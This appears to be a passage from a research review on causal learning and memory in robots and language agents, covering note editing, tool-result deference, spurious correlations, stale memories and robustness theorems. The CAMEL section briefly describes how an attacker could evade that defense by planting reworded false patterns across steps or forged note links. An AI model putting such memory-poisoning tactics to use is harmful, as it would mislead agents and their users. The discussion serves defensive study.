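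That judgment can itself rely on a correlation. In the marshmallow task, the model has to judge whether the hand has just dropped marshmallows into the bowl. Under the prompt's rule, the answer is yes if the gripper is open above the bowl and was closed before, so an empty hand that opens there also counts. Mark and colleagues report that the model sometimes counted an empty-handed drop as a success, after which the robot pressed the button too early. They describe this as a detection error, but the rule itself can produce it, because it depends on the gripper rather than the marshmallows. In the demonstrations, marshmallows would usually have fallen when the gripper opened above the bowl.

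De Haan and colleagues used the consequences of actions to decide which input features are relevant. They trained one policy with many masks, each hiding some of the features, then ran it with different masks to see which earned the most reward. In the video game Pong, they had added a number to the screen that showed the previous action. The search kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. Changing the mask is an intervention on what the policy can use, so the result is evidence of what it needs.

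In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a simulated task in which one robot arm passes a cube to another. During training, six irrelevant cubes always lay in the same places. When the researchers removed them, an ordinary policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while that of their method, Causal-ACT, fell only from 96% to 82%. With a random mask instead of the selected one, Causal-ACT's success rate was 48%, so the search for a good mask mattered a great deal.

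Causal-ACT masks features of the current image, so it hasn't shown that the approach works on a history. It also has 153,600 features to keep or discard, too many to try every combination. And a search by reward can reject a misleading feature only if relying on it lowers the reward during the search. Copying the number in Pong makes a policy play badly, but relying on cubes that never move does no harm until somebody removes them. Training the ordinary policy on scenes with varying numbers of irrelevant cubes raised its success rate to as much as 91%, but the researchers had to know in advance that the cubes might change.

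The two approaches could be combined. Dashora and colleagues acknowledge that a vision-language model may misidentify which parts of an image matter for controlling a robot, and suggest using rewards to correct it. A vision-language model could select a few events to remember, and the robot could then try the task with each event removed from its memory or replaced by one from another run. This would be practical with only a few candidates, but it would show which memories the robot needed only if the robot sometimes failed.

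## What language agents do with stored experience

The notes that language agents keep between tasks are text, so they are far easier to edit than a robot's stream of camera images. Researchers can delete a lesson, scramble it or swap it for another, and see whether the agent acts differently. This shows whether the content of a memory affects behavior, but even when it does, the agent may draw the wrong lesson from it.

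### Editing an agent's notes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, edited the stored experience of four agent systems. They used 13 language models and nine sets of tasks, ranging from household chores and web browsing to math and factual questions. Most of these systems store two kinds of experience. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of what the agent saw and did in an earlier success. Condensed experience is advice that a model has distilled from such records, such as to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous. The researchers call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes what the agent does.

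They deleted the notes but kept the heading above them, shuffled the steps of a raw record, or substituted notes unrelated to the task. They also replaced some words in the lessons with error codes, and replaced whole lessons with strings of symbols.

One test used G-Memory, a system in which several agents share a memory, on ALFWorld's 134 simulated household tasks, with Qwen3-235B as the language model.

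| Change to the memory | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4 |
| Agents' own raw records emptied | 71.6 |
| Raw reference records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 |
| Lessons replaced with meaningless symbols | 77.6 |

Turning every lesson into gibberish made the agents fail one more task out of 134, while replacing the reference records made them fail 41 more. GPT-5.2 showed the same contrast. Shuffling the steps in the agents' own records lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%, but changes to the lessons had only small or inconsistent effects.

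On factual questions, even altering the raw records made little difference. In another test, Qwen3-32B used the ExpeL system to answer 100 questions from each of two collections that require combining several facts. With its memory intact, it got 62% right on the first collection and 48% on the second. With altered raw records, it got 63% to 65% and 43% to 47%, and the ranges with altered lessons were almost the same. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

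Agents might neglect lessons only because they have raw records to copy. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ReasoningBank, a system that stores only lessons. Its agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, browsed working copies of real websites. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons or strings of symbols made little difference. Similarly, Tiwari and colleagues found that a video model did almost as well with a memory of the wrong scene as with the right one.

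In a test of six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger models completed more tasks but were still insensitive to changes in the lessons. Each model in that test had written its own lessons, and the larger ones presumably wrote better ones.

### Why a lesson may have no effect

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations, and the simplest is that many lessons are vague or don't fit the task. They examined cases in which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. In one, a user asked for the names and prices of a shop's Anker chargers. The agent with lessons typed the search term but never submitted it. It saw no chargers on the page, applied a lesson about what to do when results are missing, and told the user there were none. Without lessons, the agent pressed Enter and found them. For Qwen3-32B, lessons that distracted the agent from its task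 accounted for 62% to 79% of such failures, depending on the website.

These cases are hard to grade. In another example, a user asks how much refund to expect for an order canceled in 2022. The language model acting as judge accepted the answer the agent gave without lessons, but that answer is about an order dated May 2023 in a different example from the paper.

These failures also complicate the claim that agents ignore their lessons, because here the agents plainly followed them. If a lesson turns ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, replacing it with gibberish would change 20 results but leave the success rate the same. The main results are success rates, so they are better evidence that the lessons had little net benefit than that the agents ignored them. Comparing the agents' individual actions with real and gibberish lessons, over repeated runs to account for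 randomness, would distinguish the two explanations.

The second explanation is that models are biased toward what is happening now. The researchers estimated each part of the prompt's influence by measuring how much the output would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent the text. In the Qwen3 models, lessons had little influence, raw records had moderate influence, and the record of the current task dominated in the later layers. However, this analysis covers only the last prompt before the agent's final action, and a lesson about where to start looking could have affected the agent's choices many steps earlier.

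The third is that the model may not need the experience. Zhao and colleagues apply this to factual questions, which a model can often answer from its training, but it could apply equally to lessons about web browsing or housework. A capable model probably checks a person's exact name whether or not a note reminds it to, so deleting the note would not change its behavior even if it followed all its notes. The corrupted lessons are a weak test for a similar reason, since most of the sentence in the printed example is still readable.

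A stronger test would use a fact the model couldn't already know. For example, a note might say that the tomatoes in this house are in the third drawer, and researchers could change "third" to "fifth". An agent that uses its lessons should then open the fifth drawer. Until someone runs tests like this, the results show that current systems can mostly do without the lessons they write, but they don't show that agents are unable to use a good lesson.

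The agents' dependence on raw records may partly reflect imitation. The paper includes an irrelevant record in which the question is where somebody's father was born, but the recorded steps look up two mathematicians and answer "yes". Such a record lacks useful information and also demonstrates the task badly. If the household records were similar, some of the large drop may come from agents imitating a bad example. An agent can also benefit from a good record by copying its steps, without working out which of them made the task succeed.

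### When a tool result contradicts the model

Unlike general advice, a tool result often states the answer outright, and models tend to accept it even when it contradicts a correct fact they learned in training. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 542 factual questions. The "memory" in its title means the facts held in a model's weights after training, while the tool result enters the context window.

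The researchers tested five openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question without help and had to guess if unsure. It then received the same question with a lookup tool's output, which the researchers had made either correct or incorrect. The figures below are ranges across the four models that had been trained to follow instructions.

| Model's own answer | Tool result | What the researchers counted | How often (%) |
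|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Model keeps its own answer | 6.5–17.1 |
| Wrong | Right | Model adopts the tool's answer | 86.0–93.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Model repeats the tool's error | 78.4–86.0 |

A program that always copied the tool's result would score 0%, 100% and 100%, and these models come close to that. Two people read 120 responses these models gave to wrong tool results, and none mentioned a conflict. A model with 70 billion parameters did slightly better, keeping its correct answer in 21% of cases.

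Trusting a lookup tool is usually sensible, and some of the models' correct answers may have been lucky guesses that they had good reason to drop. These models are also much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. More generally, attempts to make a model skeptical of wrong tool results often make it reject correct ones too. Warning Llama 3.1 8B that the tool might be unreliable made it keep its correct answers 13 points more often but adopt correct tool results seven points less often. Extra training on examples where the model was right and examples where the tool was right made Google's Gemma 2 better at both keeping correct answers and accepting correct tool results. The same training made Mistral 7B keep its correct answers 42 points more often but accept correct tool results 28 points less often.

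An agent that saves its tool results could easily copy an undetected error of this kind into its notes. Varlamov and colleagues didn't test whether this happens, but when a model defers to a wrong result without comment, nothing in the record marks that result as doubtful.

### Coincidences in an agent's records

Agents use concrete records more than any other kind of experience, so a coincidence in those records could do the most damage. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines three ways this can happen and illustrates them with household tasks from ALFWorld.

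In the first case, the memory includes the confounder, which is the type of task. Agents that visit the fridge early tend to succeed, because early visits and success are both common when the task is to cool something. Across all records, the correlation between the two was 0.62, but it fell to 0.03 once the researchers took the type of task into account. An agent that overlooks the type of task might go to the fridge when it needs to heat a potato.

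In the second case, the memory doesn't record the confounder, which is how good each agent was. Agents that search a room in a spiral succeed more often because well-designed agents both search in spirals and do other things well. A poor agent that copies the spiral will still be a poor agent, but it can't learn this from its memory.

The third comes from how a system selects its records, which can turn a common effect into a collider. Suppose the system prefers short records. A run can be short because the agent cooled the tomato efficiently or because the tomato happened to be on countertop 3. According to the paper, selecting short runs makes countertop 3 look like a reason for success. But among short runs, those where the tomato started somewhere else are more likely to have been efficient, so this selection would normally have a different effect. Countertop 3 might still look good to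 an agent that sees it in many successful records and sees few failures.

To find such patterns in real data, the researchers inferred a causal graph from recorded runs and looked for correlated variables with no causal path between them. They checked each candidate statistically and by editing or replaying runs with one variable fixed. This gave them almost 22,000 pairs from four datasets covering household tasks, school science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. They planted the pairs in the records of four memory systems. A-Mem and Mem0 retrieve notes by similarity, while G-Memory and AriGraph also use links between notes.

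These are the results for the household tasks with Qwen3.6-27B. The last three columns show how often the model's reasoning relied on the planted coincidence.

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks (%) | Recorded confounder (%) | Unrecorded confounder (%) | Collider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 15.8 |
| A-Mem | 76.3 | 39.5 | 61.8 | 33.2 |
| Mem0 | 63.7 | 44.8 | 68.3 | 37.6 |
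| G-Memory | 68.9 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 41.5 |
| AriGraph | 86.2 | 52.7 | 77.4 | 45.8 |

Every memory system made the agent more accurate on ordinary tasks but also much more likely to rely on a coincidence. AriGraph increased both the most. The researchers argue that good retrieval finds misleading records as readily as useful ones because both match the query. Coincidences from an unrecorded confounder misled agents most often here, as expected, since the memory lacks the information needed to expose them. These findings are provisional because an anomaly in the paper's results for its own remedy casts doubt on all its numbers.

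The comparison with no memory also has a design problem. The researchers put the coincidences only in the memory records, so an agent without memory never saw the evidence meant to mislead it, and some of the increase was bound to happen. A more informative comparison would give agents the same number of records with the coincidence removed, for instance by adding failures that also began at the fridge. Another useful comparison would put all the records in the prompt. If the agent made the same mistakes, the fault would lie in its reasoning, not the memory system.

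Some of the test questions don't need causal knowledge either. One describes an agent that visited the fridge first and asks whether the task will succeed. The benchmark counts "yes" as spurious reasoning, but "yes" is a good prediction when the type of task isn't given, just as a low barometer reading is a good reason to expect a storm. Another question asks whether an agent should keep searching in a spiral. This question is about an intervention, so a correlation with success doesn't answer it. A fair test of whether agents learn the wrong causes from memory would use only questions about interventions.

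### How an agent confirms its own mistakes

An agent that saves a misleading coincidence to memory can retrieve it in every later task, whereas an unsaved one is lost when the conversation ends. The agent also records what it does in those tasks, so acting on a mistake can produce new records that seem to confirm it.

Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks whether or not it visits the fridge first, and it stores a note only when it succeeds. One early success happened to start at the fridge, and because of that note the agent now always starts there. After 50 more tasks, it will have about 30 new notes in which a visit to the fridge came before a success, though it would have succeeded about as often without those visits.

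If the agent also stored the 20 failures, it could see that it succeeds 60% of the time when it starts at the fridge, but it would have nothing to compare this with, because it never starts anywhere else. More records of the same behavior can't show whether starting there helps, as with the lamp that always matched the timer. To find out, the agent would have to skip the fridge in some randomly chosen tasks and record which ones.

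The robots that copied their own previous actions were caught in a faster version of this loop. Direct evidence of the slower version in language agents is limited. *The Trap of Trajectory* reports that after one misleading retrieval, accuracy fell over the following steps and sometimes partly recovered. But this happened within a task, and the researchers had planted the misleading notes, so the result doesn't measure how an agent's own mistakes build up from task to task.

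*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which an agent summarized each finished task as a lesson and added it to its memory. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm in tasks that looked similar and needed a different approach. Broad lessons were worse than lessons that included the conditions for using them. Errors accumulated as the agent added more lessons, especially when a lesson only had to improve the task it came from. Some of the harmful lessons contained a sound rule, and narrowing the conditions for using it kept the benefit and reduced the harm.

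### Adjusting what the memory retrieves

The researchers behind *The Trap of Trajectory* propose a remedy named CAMEL, which changes the vectors that a system uses to look up its notes. The idea is that notes written in the same situation have something in common that reflects the situation and not their own content. CAMEL estimates this common part by averaging the vectors of the notes already written in that step, and subtracts the average from the next one:

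h̃ = h − μ

Here h is the note's original vector, μ is the average so far and h̃ is the vector the system stores. If a step produces two notes with the vectors (5, 1) and (5, 3), the second becomes (5, 3) − (5, 1) = (0, 2). The subtraction removes the shared 5 and leaves the second note's difference from the first.

The first note stays at (5, 1) because there is nothing to average yet. When a step produces only one note, as in the paper's example of an agent that writes "took tomato 1" and moves on, the subtraction does nothing. This matters a great deal if most steps are like that. The researchers acknowledge that CAMEL helps less when steps contain few notes.

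CAMEL also chooses what to store without using the task's outcome, which avoids the collider that selecting successes would create. At retrieval, it finds the directions along which notes vary a lot between steps but little within a step, and treats them as background. If v is such a direction, shifting the query slightly along v changes a note's score in proportion to v · h̃. CAMEL moves notes whose scores would hardly change to the top of the list. It still passes every retrieved note to the model, only in a different order.

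CAMEL assumes that whatever the notes from one step have in common is irrelevant to what the agent should do, but it is often relevant. When the agent is at the fridge with a tomato in hand, every note from that moment includes this fact, and it is what makes "cool the tomato" the right next action. CAMEL applies a general rule about where causes are likely to be found rather than discovering which features are causes, and the records don't show whether the rule holds for a given task.

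In reported tests with AriGraph and Qwen3.6-27B, CAMEL raised accuracy on the household tasks from 86.2% to 93.8% and reduced reliance on unrecorded confounders from 77.4% to 58.1%. It needs no extra calls to a language model and takes well under a millisecond per operation.

But the results are too uniform to be ordinary independent measurements. The paper tests CAMEL on the household tasks with four memory systems and three language models. In all 12 combinations, reliance on the three kinds of coincidence falls by exactly 19.0, 19.3 and 18.4 points, and in 11 of them, accuracy rises by exactly 7.6 points. Repeated runs of the same combination often differ by several points, so separate experiments would not produce identical changes. CAMEL's benefit therefore remains unproven until somebody else tests it. The earlier comparison of memory systems is also in doubt, because it comes from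 the same set of results. It's clear from reasoning alone that memory can carry misleading coincidences, but we can't tell from these figures how often it misleads agents.

Even taken at face value, CAMEL's results leave AriGraph at 58.1%, about eight times the rate without a memory. *The Trap of Trajectory* describes how an attacker could get around CAMEL by rewording a false pattern several times and planting one version in each step, so that no step's average contains much of it. In systems that link their notes, CAMEL does not change the links, and a planted chain of links can look just like a real one.

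### Trying to refute a lesson before storing it

Tang and colleagues test lessons by experiment. Their system, falsification-gated self-evolution, treats each lesson as a hypothesis and writes it in a fixed form that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check. The agent then tries the lesson out temporarily on up to 40 test tasks, and the system compares its results with and without the lesson. By default, it stores the lesson only if

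G ≥ 0.03, F ≤ 0.05 and D ≤ 0.01

G is the average improvement on eight tasks where the lesson should help, on a scale from 0 to 1. F is the share of 16 other tasks, chosen to expose overgeneralization, on which the lesson lowers the score or fails to have its expected effect. D is the average loss on 16 tasks that the agent could already solve.

The lesson "always go to the fridge first" might pass on cooling tasks, but it would fail when the task is to heat a potato. If a lesson is useful and fails only in recognizable situations, the system narrows its conditions once and tests it again. This lesson might become "go to the fridge when the task is to cool something". The system rejects lessons that still fail. It also monitors stored lessons and stops retrieving those that cause too many problems.

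This procedure has an important advantage over any adjustment to stored records because it is an intervention that adds a lesson and changes nothing else. For example, searching in a spiral may go with success in the records because good agents do it. The test gives the same agent the same tasks with and without the advice to search in a spiral, so the quality of the agent can't explain a difference in results. If spirals don't help, G will be close to zero, and the system will reject the lesson even though nobody has identified the confounder.

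In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that improved the target tasks by more than the required amount but failed 23% of the tasks designed to refute them. An agent that stored every lesson that worked on similar tasks would have kept all 101. When Tang and colleagues removed the refutation tasks, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and the success rate on WebArena, a test of web browsing, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Letting a language model judge the lessons instead of checking actual outcomes lowered the success rate to 36.7%.

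The comparison with other methods is less clear because many of them used different language models. With GPT-4o, the method scored 39.2% on WebArena, compared with 36.7% for the best competing method using the same model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, it completed 78.8% of the goals in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, compared with 68.2% for the best competing method. The rate of harmful lessons is also uncertain. The headline figure is 3.6%, but the rate was higher on ten of 14 benchmarks, reaching 12% to 13% in tests of long-term memory for conversations.

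An unreliable lesson can pass the test by chance. With 16 refutation tasks, a single failure is a rate of 6.25%, which by default is enough to block a lesson. But a lesson that fails in 17% of such situations still has about a one in 20 chance of passing all 16. Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter version of the rule, which allows for this uncertainty, keeps the true failure rate below the limit with high probability. That guarantee requires more tasks and covers only situations like those the tasks were drawn from.

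Testing a lesson also takes many runs. Running forty tasks with and without it takes 80, unless the system can reuse earlier results, and the system may propose three lessons after every task. Each test needs an outcome that a program can check, such as whether an order appears in a database. Much of what an agent might learn about a user's preferences, or about how to write a good report, can't be checked this way.

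ReasoningBank's agents did better with lessons than without them, but meaningless symbols worked about as well. If a lesson is compared only with no lesson, it could therefore pass the test even if its content does nothing. A further control would be to run the same tasks with an irrelevant lesson of the same length, which would show whether the original lesson's content helped the agent.

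## Whether learning causes makes a system reliable

Testing a lesson before storing it can show that the lesson works on the tasks an agent has tried. Many researchers hope for more from causal knowledge, namely that a system that has learned the right causes will keep working in conditions nobody tried. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Shortcuts fail when the correlations behind them change.
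2. The mechanisms by which causes produce their effects tend to stay the same.
3. So a system that has learned the causes stays reliable when conditions change.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes nearly the same argument and calls a policy that uses only causal predictors "inherently robust to distribution shifts". Its example of a shortcut is a driving agent that trains mostly in clear weather and learns that a blue sky means it is safe to accelerate.

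No system works well under every possible change, so reliability here means performing well across a stated set of changed conditions. A self-driving car may be reliable in rain, fog and darkness but not in a country where people drive on the other side of the road.

### When the lamp changes and when the timer changes

Take the device in which a timer drives both a lamp and a bell, and suppose the timer is on record. The lamp matches the timer in 80% of minutes. The bell follows the timer 90% of the time, ringing when it is on and staying silent when it is off. One network predicts the bell from the lamp and another predicts it from the timer. The first is right when the lamp and the bell both match the timer, and also when neither does:

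0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the wiring changes so that the lamp matches the timer only 20% of the time, the accuracy of the network that uses the lamp falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The network that uses the timer is still right 90% of the time, as the argument predicts.

Now suppose a repair reverses the link between the timer and the bell, so that 90% of the time the bell does the opposite of what the timer indicates.

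| Lamp matches timer | Timer's effect on the bell | Right when predicting from lamp | Right when predicting from timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | As in training | 74% | 90% |
| 20% | As in training | 26% | 90% |
| 80% | Reversed | 26% | 10% |
| 20% | Reversed | 74% | 10% |

The timer is a cause of the bell in every row, so the second network never has the wrong cause. But after the repair, what it learned about the timer's effect is out of date. In the last row the shortcut even does much better, because the two changes happen to cancel out. Step 3 therefore holds unless the relevant mechanism changes.

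Defenders of the argument can reply that most changes affect few mechanisms. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) describes this way of modeling distribution shifts. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) explains that if this is accurate, a system with a causal model has to relearn only the few mechanisms that changed. It also shows that a causal model adapts much faster than a non-causal one when the intervention is on the cause. This is a good reason to want causal models, but a system that adapts faster can still fail before it has adapted.

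A poor memory can also undo the advantage. According to *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), a linear predictor may ignore non-causal features when it has exact measurements of the causes, but it gives them some weight when the measurements are noisy. Suppose the network's memory of the timer is right only 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the lamp. Predicting from the remembered timer is then right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time, worse than the lamp's 74%. Training will favor the lamp even though the memory contains the cause, and the network's accuracy will drop to 26% when the lamp's wiring changes.

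### Causal predictors on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the argument on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the outcome. On every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Machine-learning methods designed to exploit causes did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

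The lamp example suggests one reason. If the timer isn't in the dataset, a model that ignores the lamp can only guess and is right half the time. A model that uses the lamp does better as long as the lamp matches the timer in more than half of the minutes. A non-causal feature can therefore substitute for a missing cause, and the relationship between them has to change a lot before using the feature is worse than ignoring it.

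*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the non-causal features in these datasets were stable across domains, while the relation between several causal features and the outcome shifted. On this view, the study shows that the argument's assumptions failed and leaves open whether the conclusion follows when they hold. This is a fair defense of the logic, but it removes most of the argument's practical value. Developers were supposed to use step 2 to decide which features to trust before seeing the new conditions, and in these datasets they would have chosen badly.

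Causal models do predict better under other changes. In an example from *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a non-causal model made smaller errors than a causally constrained one on familiar data, but larger errors once the correlations among the inputs changed. Relying on a non-causal correlation can therefore be the better choice when conditions are stable or the cause is missing from the data, as long as someone checks that the correlation still holds.

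### Robust agents must have learned causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result in the opposite direction, from reliability to causal knowledge. An agent's regret is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible one. If an agent has low regret across a rich enough set of distribution shifts, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The reconstruction is exact if the agent has no regret, but a little regret introduces roughly proportional errors and may leave out weak causal links.

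Choices can reveal causes when the right choice depends on the causal structure, as in a bet on whether the bell will ring. The agent must bet before seeing the lamp, and it knows that somebody will silence the bell with probability 0.2 and otherwise switch the lamp on by hand. If a wire runs from the lamp to the bell, the bell will ring with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the agent should bet on it. If a hidden timer drives both, the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the agent should bet against it.

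An observer can work out the exact numbers from more bets. In the world with the wire, a perfect agent changes its bet when the chance of silencing the bell passes 4/9, because the chance of not silencing it is then 5/9, and 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5. Anyone who sees where the bet changes can therefore calculate the 0.9. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

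- The agent does well under every local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of these. The interventions cover all the variables that affect its score, including any it can't observe.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect those variables. Predicting the weather qualifies, but steering a drone doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the conditions. Otherwise an agent could do well by always making the same choice.
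- Each variable has finitely many values, and the true causal model has no loops and includes every common cause.

Even then the theorem has exceptions, but they have measure zero, like those in the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem also assumes the agent knows which change has occurred. This doesn't weaken the result, because an agent that copes without this information could also cope with it.

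Richens and Everitt point out that adapting to new conditions implicitly requires causal discovery. An agent that has only watched the lamp and the bell can't know which bet to make, no matter how long its memory is.

The theorem shows that a robust system must have causal knowledge, but not that this knowledge is enough to make a system robust. Richens and Everitt do prove a limited converse, that one can compute the best decision given a complete causal model and a description of the change. In the lamp example, a network told about the repair could reverse its predictions and be right 90% of the time again. But real changes usually come unannounced, and a system with a causal model still has to compute the best decision from it.

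### New goals in the same environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. Their agent sees the complete state of its environment and can pursue goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence. Its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices, an observer can then estimate P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

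√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15 if the agent can handle ten steps and 0.06 if it can handle 50. In the proof, the agent again has to choose between two goals. A robot might have to commit to its grip holding at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which the robot changes its choice shows roughly how often its grip holds. The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because they can choose perfectly without revealing these probabilities.

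A model of this kind covers the effects of the agent's own actions. It doesn't show how two features of the environment affect each other at the same moment, and an agent can reach every goal without knowing this. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Completing a hundred tasks in one kitchen is therefore weaker evidence of a household robot's causal knowledge than completing ten tasks in deliberately altered kitchens.

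### Agents that have to remember what changed

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption and allowed the agent to act partly at random. The extension reveals little about memory, because its goals refer to the true state of the environment, and an agent can reach such a goal without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random, which requires no memory of what the agent has seen. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, even a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying environment.

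Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that an agent always performs worse, by a calculable amount, if its memory doesn't distinguish two histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident predictions. For example, suppose the timer is on, and the network has to predict the bell without being told whether the repair has taken place. The current observation is the same either way. If the network's memory doesn't distinguish histories before the repair from histories after it, the network must respond the same way to both, and it will be right 50% of the time on average instead of 90%. The proof assumes only that the agent performs well on average, not on every task.

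Short records are enough here. In the ten minutes after the repair, the bell would fail to match the timer about nine times, and a network that had learned to check for such mismatches could switch its rule.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a similar theorem for actions in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* and tested it in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent has to reach the end of the upper or the lower branch, but in some episodes the "up" and "down" commands are swapped. Choosing a branch at random succeeds half the time. Agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, often because they never committed to a branch. Three kinds of agent with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and a memoryless agent that was told whether the commands were swapped always succeeded. Each figure comes from only eight training runs, so the differences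 among the agents with memory may be due to chance.

When the agents first reached the fork, a probe of their internal features did no better than chance at detecting the swap. Once an agent with memory had tried a branch and returned, the probe was right at least 97% of the time. The agent had intervened and remembered the result. This is good evidence that memory can make an agent more reliable by helping it tell which conditions it is in. However, both conditions had occurred in training, so the experiment doesn't show what the agents would do if somebody swapped "left" and "right".

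*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies the same idea in a planner that tracks how likely each possible shift and each possible state is.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the decision

A system can have causal knowledge and not use it. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. In ForkWorld, one agent had a memory and the label for the swap, and a decoder reading its internal features correctly predicted the result of every command at the fork, but the agent succeeded only 78% of the time.

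Something similar happens with stale records, which are a problem that memory itself creates. A stored record describes the conditions at the time of writing, so any later change can make it wrong. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then ask whether the user still cycles, make a request that assumes so, or simply ask for a commuting plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the existing systems they tested, with these scores in percent:

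| What changed | Recognizes that the record is outdated | Rejects a request that assumes it | Adjusts its advice unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded fact itself, such as the user's city | 92 | 30 | 71 |
| Something that affects the recorded fact, such as a broken leg | 69 | 14 | 55 |

The second row is harder because the assistant has to work out what the new event causes. But even in the first row, the model often recognized a change when asked about it and then gave advice that ignored it. Newer models may do better, and some scenarios are ambiguous. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in a boot. This counts as evidence that the user has moved, but the user might just be traveling.

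Adding a memory system to GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, helped in only one of five cases. That system, LightMem, usually retrieved the new information, but it had flagged only 3.3% of the conflicting old entries it found as needing an update. Chao and colleagues built a system that checks which old records still hold whenever new information arrives. With this system, the same model's overall score rose from 9% to 68%, although it adjusted its advice unprompted less often than Gemini did. *PACMI* (2026) tests longer chains, in which a second record depends on an outdated one and a third depends on the second.

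### What a test score can support

A high score on held-out examples is evidence of reliability only under the conditions those examples came from. Good scores under changed conditions are evidence of reliability under those changes and of some causal knowledge, though only of the distinctions the tests require. As Nayebi points out, an agent can pass without representing anything useful if one answer is almost always correct. Developers also cannot apply Richens and Everitt's theorem to an ordinary benchmark, because it assumes good performance across far more interventions than a benchmark tests. Ten on-off variables, each of which can be forced on, forced off or left alone, allow 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 different interventions, not counting random mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still implies some causal knowledge, though less than a complete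 model.

To show that a system relies on a particular cause, researchers need one test that changes the cause while holding the suspected shortcut fixed, and another that changes the shortcut while holding the cause fixed. For the bell, that means setting the timer and the lamp separately and seeing which one the prediction follows. To show that memory helps, they need a test that replaces a stored record with a wrong or outdated one. If the system acts on its own predictions, these tests should be rollouts and not just comparisons with recordings.

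A developer should also change what the cause does, as the repair did to the timer. Even a system that has learned the right causes will then make mistakes at first, so the test should count how many it makes before it recovers.
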